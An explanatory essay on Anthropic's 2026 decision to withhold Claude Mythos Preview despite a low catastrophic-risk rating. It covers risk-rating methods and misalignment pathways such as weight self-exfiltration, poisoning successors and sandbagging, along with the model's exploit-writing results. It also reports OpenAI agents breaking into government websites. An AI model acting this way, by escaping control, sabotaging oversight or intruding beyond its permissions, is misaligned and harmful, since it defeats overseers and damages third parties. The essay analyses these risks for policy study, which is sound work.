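# Withholding a Frontier AI Model from Public Release When Its Measured Catastrophic Risk Is Low

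## What withholding a model means, and what a "low" risk rating says

A frontier AI model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest that exists at the time. A company that has finished training and testing such a model normally sells access to it. If the company withholds the model, the public cannot get it, either temporarily or permanently, though the company may still use it every day. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview although it had rated the catastrophic risk from the model as low. The two judgements appear to conflict, since a model with little chance of causing a catastrophe seems fit to sell.

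Much of the conflict between withholding a model and rating its risk "low" goes away once the terms are clear. A company can withhold a model from the public and still give outsiders access to it. Anthropic's "low" rating applies only to certain kinds of harm, and the company has not tied its rating scale to numbers.

### Forms of access

The narrowest form of access is internal deployment, in which only the developer's staff and systems use the model for coding, research or other work. Mythos Preview reached this stage on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, staff spent 24 hours beforehand checking whether an early version might damage internal systems, the first such review Anthropic had held before internal use.

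A developer can widen access one step by giving the model to chosen partners on terms it sets. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work. General availability is wider still, and lets anyone who signs up or pays use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer still runs the model on machines it controls, so every request passes through its safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them), monitoring, and identity checks. Releasing downloadable weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, gives the widest access. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals.

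A developer can reverse the first three levels of access by closing a partner's account, blocking a type of request or switching the model off. It cannot undo what users have already done, such as finding a software flaw with the model's help. It also cannot switch off downloaded weights, because the copies are on other people's machines. Theft has much the same effect at any level of access, since a thief who copies the weights of even a purely internal model escapes all the developer's controls. For this reason, safety policies often cover protection of the weights, even for models that nobody outside the company can use.

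Developers can also combine these forms. In a restricted release, the developer admits only chosen users or blocks some capabilities. In a staged release, it widens access in steps, with a review before each one. A model can therefore be on general sale while only vetted users have access to its most dangerous capabilities.

### How Anthropic arrives at a rating

Anthropic makes its ratings under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk that it first published in 2023. Under the current version, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months covering all its models, including those it runs only internally. When a new model is "significantly more capable" than the ones in the last report, Anthropic must also explain how that model changes the analysis. The Mythos Preview rating is an update of this kind to Anthropic's *Risk Report*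 (2026), which was published in February and centres on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The ratings cover four kinds of danger. The first is that a model might help people with only basic technical training obtain known chemical or biological weapons. The second is that it might help a better-funded team with expert backing develop novel ones. The third is sabotage by a misaligned model, one that acts on aims its developers did not intend, for instance by corrupting the safety research it is helping with. The fourth is automated research and development fast enough to upset the balance of power between or within nations.

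For each danger, Anthropic describes a threat model, which sets out who or what would cause the harm and how. It then tests whether the AI model has the abilities needed to cause harm in that way. For novel weapons, outside experts tested a version of Mythos Preview without its trained refusals, so that a refusal would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. In a separate trial, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios and assessed whether their plans were feasible. None of the participants, and no model working with its own software tools, produced a plan without critical shortcomings. In designing biological sequences, by contrast, the model came close to matching leading human experts. Throughout, Anthropic assessed how much more help the model gave than 2023 tools could. It concluded that Mythos Preview was too weak in open-ended scientific reasoning and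 strategic judgement to cross the threshold.

How much the risk rating depends on safeguards varies considerably between known and novel weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic thought the model might save even experts substantial time, but rated the risk "very low but not negligible" because of classifiers, access controls and security around the weights. For novel weapons, it relied mainly on the model's limits, and wrote that the risk would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. So withholding the model is not the only reason for the low rating.

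After specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment, one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision about what the evidence means for the analysis in the latest risk report. The resulting risk rating is expressed as a phrase, such as "low."

| Danger | February 2026, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible |
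| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage by misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Picture not dramatically changed, with less confidence |

The sabotage row shows how coarse the scale is. Anthropic judged that the risk rose between February and April, but the main phrase describing it stayed the same.

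The meaning of a "low" rating also depends on whether it refers to marginal or absolute risk. Anthropic's risk reports consider both. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's own models add to the danger that other companies' models already pose, while absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A model can have low marginal risk simply because competitors' models are just as dangerous.

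### What counts as catastrophic

Anthropic gives two very different definitions of catastrophic risk in a single footnote of the system card. For the Responsible Scaling Policy, the term means the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For legal compliance, Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, where the term covers foreseeable and material risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people, or financial damage of $1 billion.

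The four verdicts were made under the policy, so they use the first definition. Almost any event that destabilised global systems would also kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, but many events could cause that much harm without destabilising global systems. A catastrophe in the compliance sense must therefore be at least as likely as one in the policy's sense, and could be much more likely. For example, a month-long wave of attacks on hospital and banking software that did $5 billion of damage would reach five times the compliance threshold, but it probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the policy.

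Anthropic held Mythos Preview back mainly because of concern about software attacks, which are not among the four rated dangers. It reported its tests of the model's cyber abilities in a separate chapter of the system card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the omission of cyberattacks odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's second risk report (August 2026). He accepted that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to meet the definition, but thought the company had to deal with them in practice.

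### Words without probabilities

Anthropic (2026) introduced its risk reports on its policy page as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the summary of findings in the February report and the summary in the Mythos Preview system card include no probabilities for their verdicts. A reader could take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred per year or one in a hundred thousand, and neither summary specifies which is closer. Anthropic does give a figure in a footnote of the February report, but it is a ratio. If AI models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely than it would otherwise be, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. The absolute level of risk cannot be calculated from this ratio without the baseline probability.

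The August report comes closer to a calculation. An outside reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, sets out its structure. Anthropic first separates misalignment that emerges by itself in training from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. It then lists eight pathways to disaster, among them a model that copies its own weights to outside computers and a model that poisons the training data of its successors. For misalignment that emerges by itself and does harm along one of these pathways, it distinguishes three types: misalignment the company already knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each type is a product:

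expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Adding up the three products gives the risk along the listed pathways. The arithmetic is sound, but Anthropic filled in the formula with words instead of numbers. For known misalignment, it rates the probability as high (the company has seen examples) and both the harm and the unprevented share as low. For unknown misalignment across many situations, it rates the probability as very low and the unprevented share as "somewhat low", and the LessWrong guide finds no rating for the harm. There is no rule for multiplying "high" by "low" by "low", so the total is a judgement too.

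According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument led to a combined rating of "very low" for these pathways, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Here "low" means roughly "very low, if our reasoning holds". In the February verdict on novel weapons, the company wrote "low" and stated its uncertainty separately, so a "low" rating doesn't always include an allowance for error. Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, which by itself kept the combined rating from being any lower.

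The ratings still rank dangers against each other and show the direction of change from one report to the next. Readers can also criticize the reasoning behind them, which a bare percentage would not allow. But the ratings don't show how large a risk Anthropic was accepting.

### From safety levels to an overall judgement

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked differently. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first version paired capability levels with packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the company could not put the matching safeguards in place. The central question for each new model was therefore whether it had reached that level, which was close to a yes-or-no question. Anthropic sorted its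 tests by whether they could rule a dangerous ability in or out.

Version 3 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, keeps the capability thresholds but loosens the requirements that follow from crossing them. Anthropic must still state which thresholds a model has crossed, but the policy now relies more on an overall assessment of risk that takes safeguards into account. If the safeguards clearly keep a risk low, the company may spend less effort determining whether the model has crossed the threshold. The policy now calls for a "strong argument" that the harm in question will not become significantly more likely, instead of prescribing a numbered level of protection as the old version did.

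Some thresholds are still quite exact. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation. In Anthropic's example of such a doubling, computing power and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

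Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of competition. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone, but it does promise to follow them where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset that the policy no longer looked like a binding commitment, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise it.

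In April, for example, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people build them. In the system card, Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, simply because they make people more productive. It said this reading missed the danger it had in mind and that it would probably change the text, which it did on 26 May. The new threshold is whether a model can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. That seems closer to the real worry. thezvi nevertheless argued that companies should honour their thresholds even in cases they think should not count, because that is the purpose of a commitment.

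The new policy does not require Anthropic to release a model because its risk is rated low. On 2 April Anthropic amended the policy to make clear that the company could pause development, or take similar measures, even where the policy did not require it. The Mythos Preview system card, published five days later, states in a footnote that the policy had not required Anthropic to withhold the model.

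### OpenAI's levels, and the main cases

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, still builds its policy around thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework has a High level and a more serious Critical level, both defined by what a model can do. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the first model to reach that level. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. OpenAI based its decision on benchmarks and on work with experts, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox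 and ran commands on the host computer.

A Critical rating requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI separately judged that those safeguards were sufficient. AFP reported that the company began rolling out Astra on 3 September, at first reserving the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

The two companies' labels can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's describes an ability before safeguards and Anthropic's describes the risk that remains after them. "Critical" therefore does not mean that OpenAI thinks a disaster is likely, nor does Anthropic's "low" mean that Mythos Preview is harmless. The labels are even harder to compare for cybersecurity, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for the ability that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical.

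Three more models complete the set of cases. On 28 May, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that stronger safeguards would soon let it offer Mythos-level models to all customers. Claude Fable 5 followed in June. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it was heavily using an internal model more capable than its best public ones and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

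The ratings in the table come from different scales. The Fable 5 entry is the August risk report's rating for all of Anthropic's models together.

| Model | Published rating | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Catastrophic risk low | Withheld from the public; chosen partners only, for cyber defence |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Catastrophic risk low, for all the company's models together | General availability with safeguards |
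| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical cyber capability; safeguards judged sufficient | Released, with advanced cyber functions restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Unpublished, as far as is known | Planned release shelved |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | Misalignment risk low, assessed together with Claude Mythos 5 | Internal deployment only |

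## The decision on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic began to treat Claude Mythos Preview differently while still training it. Early results suggested very strong general abilities, and Anthropic worried about what such a model might do inside the company's own computer systems.

### From training to the announcement

Anthropic had let staff use earlier models in tools such as Claude Code, where the model writes and executes code on a real computer, as soon as a new version did well enough on tests held during training. This time the company kept the first usable version out of those tools for 24 hours while people from its alignment, security and interpretability teams (the last study what goes on inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks. They replayed a week of real coding requests from colleagues, looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose in tests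 of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys. The model refused to steal either, even under pressure. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

Research leaders reviewed the findings, and Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February 2026, the day version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The review had missed the model's worst behaviour, rare but serious reckless actions that staff saw only later, during monitored everyday use. Anthropic's automated testing tool had trouble imitating the long working sessions that worried the company most, and the worst behaviours were so rare that only a large number of sessions would have shown them. The small test group also limited the variety of tasks the model met, and the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to concentrate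 on the most blatant failures. The company still thought the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

Over the following weeks, a small team of Anthropic researchers used the model to search for unknown flaws in widely used software. Because of what it found, the company offered access to a small number of partners for cyber defence. Many of them had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it.

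On 7 April, Anthropic introduced the programme for these partners in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It eventually aimed to let all its users work safely with models of the same class, once it had better ways to block their most dangerous outputs. The same day, it published a technical post on cybersecurity and the system card, its first for a model it was not releasing generally.

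### The four risk conclusions

Anthropic was much more confident in some of its four conclusions on catastrophic risk than in others. In its summary, it claimed that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if the model were made generally available, but it did not claim this for the other three dangers.

Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible. It applied strong safeguards because it was hard to tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, and most of the test results justified that caution. The model scored well on almost every automated test of the knowledge behind known biological weapons, and results also improved in a trial where people used it to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. It did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 only at evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The rating therefore depends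 on the safeguards continuing to work, and general availability would expose them to far more hostile users than access for a few dozen partners does. But Anthropic had given the same rating in February, when its strongest model was Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, so wide access would not necessarily have changed the rating.

Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, based on the model's limitations. Besides the flawed plans from the trial with biology graduates, experts who probed the model complained that it over-engineered its experiments, misjudged how complex a workable design needed to be and could not reliably tell feasible plans from infeasible ones. The experts themselves regularly constructed largely feasible scenarios. The model has the same weaknesses whoever uses it, so the conclusion could hold even under general availability. Anthropic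 was uncertain because it did not know how much the model might speed up a team that already had the expertise to develop such a weapon.

Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low but higher than for its previous models. Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model by nearly every measure, but it was also more capable and worked with less supervision, so a rare failure could do more damage. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the main argument behind the rating was that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misaligned goals if the model had them. In its separate report on this risk, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but it considered the same standard of rigour insufficient for more capable ones. In an early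 copy of the report, Anthropic wrote that it had "an achievable path" to keeping such risks low, and in a later copy it narrowed the claim to "at least the alignment failure modes we have identified".

The conclusion on automated research was the least certain. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would cross Anthropic's threshold. To check for one, the company combined its internal benchmark results into a single score for each model and fitted a line with one bend to the scores over time. The line rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steeply after the bend as before it, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. Taken at face value, most of that range is more than a doubling.

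Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who reported no significant help from the models then available. It also pointed out that any AI contribution to the steeper line came from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself. Technical staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. It also investigated several early reports that the model had made a major discovery by itself, and found that the model had contributed less than first reported.

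The results of an outside test were more mixed. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to match Mythos Preview's result. But the model also judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic relied mostly on everyday experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and conceded that the interviews were both its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate in public.

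### A decision the policy did not require

None of these conclusions led Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the model's skill at them could not have triggered any of its rules. By Anthropic's reading, the policy would have let the company sell Mythos Preview to everyone, provided the safeguards against weapons were in place.

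One can see this as a failure of the policy, since it missed the ability that worried Anthropic most. A kinder interpretation, which fits the policy's definition of catastrophe, is that Anthropic wrote the policy for threats to civilisation and used ordinary judgement for a smaller, more specific danger. That danger was still substantial. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic estimated that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year, though it warned that such estimates are difficult. A 1% rise would add $5 billion a year, well above the $1 billion in the company's compliance definition of catastrophic risk.

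The footnote also means that no published rule determined when the withholding should end. Anthropic had named better safeguards as a condition, but it could decide for itself when it had met that condition.

### The search for unknown flaws

Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills. One of these skills is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that weaken its security. Another is writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to do something the owner has not allowed, such as taking control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post from May, that they had been most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

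Existing tests could no longer measure these skills well. Cybench is a set of puzzles from professional security competitions, and Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic used, in all ten tries. CyberGym gives a model a general description of a known flaw in real open-source software and tests whether it can reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of 1,507 flaws, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Known flaws are also less useful for testing because a model may have read about them in training.

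Anthropic therefore had the model look for zero-day vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post that accompanied the announcement, describes the set-up. Researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work alone. They ran many copies in parallel on different files, then had another copy review each report to remove trivial findings.

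The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The model found it during about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote a working exploit that gave complete control of a server, with no human help after the first request. Even Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

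Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of high-severity and critical flaws, but had confirmed far fewer. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand, agreeing exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. The claim of thousands depends on the remaining reports being equally good, but the 198 may not be typical because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first. Almost nobody outside could check the rest. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing details of the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that, once the flaws are fixed, it can release the reports and show that it already had them in April. Until then, outsiders can't use the fingerprints to learn what the reports contain.

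### Tests of exploits and whole attacks

Two of Anthropic's tests measured how far models could get in turning a flaw into an exploit. In one, researchers gave each model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, all since fixed by Mozilla, and asked it to turn them into working exploits. They ran 250 trials, five from each of 50 starting points. The test copy lacked the browser's outer sandbox and some other defences, so a successful exploit would not have been enough to compromise an ordinary user's computer. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still beat the earlier models when the researchers removed them.

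For the other test, Anthropic ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded, on a five-step scale, the worst crash they could cause. The top step is complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got past the second step only once, while Mythos Preview reached the top on ten separate, fully patched targets.

Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. After several thousand scans, it had found ways for someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine to take full control, but the kernel's layers of defence stopped it from producing an exploit that worked remotely.

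The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out an entire attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, describes a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, and it did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It failed on another simulated network, which imitates industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part.

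In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial range in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview each took over the company network in 3 of 10. Attackers in these simulations start with access to the network, no defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, and that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

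In May, after the decision, Cheng and colleagues reported more evidence on exploits from two tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 past flaws in the JavaScript engine behind Chrome, and its top score requires running code of the attacker's choice. ExploitGym, which several universities developed with help from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both tests itself, and the ExploitBench researchers checked its transcripts.

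| Test | What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Working exploit | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181, apparently in 250 attempts |
| Open-source projects, about 7,000 entry points | Complete control of the program | 0 | 10 |
| AISI company network, April | All 32 steps completed | None (average 16 steps) | 3 of 10 attempts (average 22 steps) |
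| ExploitBench, May | Running the attacker's code | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 flaws |
| ExploitGym, May | Running the attacker's code through the intended flaw | 15 of 898 tasks | 157 of 898 tasks |

Sceptics still suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were exaggerated. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, largely supported Anthropic's claims about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), compared with 2 or 3 months for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributed some of the scepticism to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger and, by Epoch AI's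 account, also produced AISI's results in May.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Organisations that used the model reported far more serious flaws in April and May than in 2025, but they were also spending much more on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The evidence for a big advance is therefore strongest for writing exploits, the skill that Cheng and colleagues said had worried them most.

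### The argument for withholding

Anthropic did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but its publications of 7 April contain one:

1. The ability to find and exploit software flaws serves both attack and defence.
2. If everyone got the model at once, attackers could use the flaws it finds before defenders had fixed them.
3. A developer that gives broad access cannot take back what people have already done with it.
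4. A limited group of defenders can use the ability first and repair important software before attackers have anything similar.

From these it follows that the developer should start with the defenders and keep the model from everyone else for a time.

There is good evidence that the ability helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for security work. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning that also make the model better at repairing flaws. Exploits can help defenders too. The researchers might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as unusable from the source code alone, and only the working exploit showed that it was dangerous. But attackers may gain more than defenders from this particular model, because they need an exploit to use a flaw, whereas defenders can often fix it without one. The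 model improved most clearly at writing exploits, and only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index deals explicitly with defence.

The backlog of flaws best supports the claim that attackers could move faster. On 7 April, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unfixed. Human reviewers have to check each serious report before it goes out, and Anthropic gives maintainers up to 135 days before it publishes the details. Attackers face neither delay, and the model produced one of the more complicated Linux exploits in less than a day for under $2,000, work that would once have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

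It is less certain how much damage would have followed. AISI's networks had no defenders, and the Linux kernel withstood attacks from outside. Sceptics also noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no cyber catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview would have been safe to sell, because the version partners had was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues themselves expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Some people feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The case for withholding the model therefore rests on the danger during a transition of unknown length.

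Broad access cannot be recalled, since people can keep, copy or sell an exploit after they lose access to the model. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could have used the model. He contrasted the decision with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model, which the company held back out of general caution without knowing what the effects would be. Exploits lose their value as people install patches, but many systems go unpatched for a long time, and Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to flaws that already have a patch.

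The claim that defenders can use the ability first is the hardest to establish, because it depends on how long the head start lasts. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. A flaw that Anthropic reported in April would reach its 135-day limit in August or September, before that period began, so in theory there was time to fix at least the early findings. But by May, GPT-5.5 already matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's company network. Defenders outside the programme also did not have access to the model, although Carlini and colleagues thought these defenders could find many flaws with models already on sale.

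The four premises don't fully justify withholding the model, since Anthropic could have sold it to everyone and blocked requests for help with attacks. Anthropic also needed to show that it had no adequate way to block them in April. It did have classifiers that sorted requests into three groups: clearly prohibited work such as writing computer worms, risky work with some honest uses such as developing exploits, and common work such as looking for flaws. For its partners, the classifiers only monitored use, so that defenders could work freely. For future models on general sale, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited requests and most of the risky ones, and it wanted to try this first on a less dangerous Opus model.

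By June, Anthropic thought its cyber safeguards were good enough, and it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. In the system card for Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, it judged that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

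## Reasons to withhold that a catastrophic-risk rating leaves out

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks, which it did not rate under its policy. Developers can have other good reasons to withhold a model with a low catastrophic-risk rating. The likely harm may be serious but too small to count as a catastrophe. The risk may be low only because few people have access to the model. Or the model may be too unreliable to sell.

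A developer that is considering general availability has to weigh, at least roughly:

net value of release = benefit to users − rated catastrophic harm − unrated catastrophic harm − smaller harms

The expected value of each harm is its probability multiplied by its size. A catastrophic-risk rating covers only the rated catastrophes, and sometimes only under restricted access. The net value of release can therefore be negative even when the rating is low, so a developer can rate the risk as low and still withhold the model without contradicting itself. But the developer has to show that the other harms outweigh the benefit.

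### Serious harm short of a catastrophe

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Australian government websites. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), they accessed non-public data and added files to the server, and OpenAI apologised in September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that the United Nations found the agents had used similar methods on its websites.

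Neither account mentions a death, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so these break-ins seem to fall well short of both of Anthropic's definitions of catastrophic risk. They still led a Senate subcommittee to plan a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general to ask a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards that a third party had approved.

If a model occasionally does this kind of thing, general sale would multiply the number of incidents. Suppose customers give a model two million long tasks a day, and it breaks into somebody else's system once in every million tasks. That is two break-ins a day, or 730 a year. If each one costs $200,000 to investigate and repair, the total is $146 million a year. No single break-in would be close to a catastrophe, and even the yearly total would be below $1 billion.

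Almost every useful product does some harm, though, and a developer that refused to accept any could release almost nothing. If each of those two million daily tasks were worth just one dollar more to the customer than it cost, the yearly benefit would be $730 million, five times the damage. The comparison is less comfortable because the people who suffer the break-ins are not the people who benefit, but smaller harms still don't automatically justify withholding a model. They do if they outweigh its benefits, or if a short delay would prevent most of them with little loss.

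### Dangers outside the rating

A rating can also leave out a harm because of its kind, however large the harm is. Anthropic rated four specific dangers, so its ratings of Mythos Preview would not have covered even a cyberattack that destabilised global systems.

thezvi thought the missing danger was itself catastrophic. When Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, he replied that a catastrophe would in fact have happened if the company had released the model to everyone, because of what it could do for attackers. He found it alarming that the new policy had not picked this up, especially as Anthropic already knew about the model when it adopted the policy.

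If he is right about the size of the danger, Anthropic's "low" rating was accurate for the four dangers it had examined but not for catastrophic risk as a whole. If the attacks would have cost billions without threatening civilisation, the rating was accurate overall, and cyberattacks are one of the smaller harms. The April tests can't show which is true, but Anthropic had a reason to withhold the model in either case.

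OpenAI's framework does have a cyber threshold, so it would have covered this danger, but every list of dangers is incomplete. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to improve AI systems. A model that is unusually good at financial fraud might not fit any of these categories.

For thezvi, the decision therefore depended on trust in Anthropic. He thinks Anthropic will do the sensible thing without a rule if it is willing to, and that the policy won't save anyone if it isn't. This seems too pessimistic about rules, because outsiders can at least see when a company breaks a published rule, but may never learn that it ignored a danger no rule covered.

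### Ratings that assume restricted access

An absence of harm while only a few dozen organisations can use a model doesn't show that it would be safe to release publicly. Anthropic's rating for known biological and chemical weapons depended partly on access controls, so it doesn't prove that the model would be equally safe if everyone could use it.

Restricting access lowers the risk partly by limiting the number of attempts. In Anthropic's trial with the laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, the testers counted critical failures, which are errors serious enough to ruin the whole attempt. According to thezvi's summary, people averaged about ten without the model's help, five with Claude Opus 4.6 and four with Mythos Preview. He estimated that with an average of four, about 2% of attempts would have no critical failures.

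His estimate follows if the errors occur independently of each other. The chance of none is then e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%. For somebody who can try again and again, the chance of at least one protocol without a critical failure is

1 − (1 − 0.018)ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts. This gives about 17% for 10 attempts and 84% for 100. A few dozen vetted partners are unlikely to make even one such attempt, but among millions of customers, a handful might make many.

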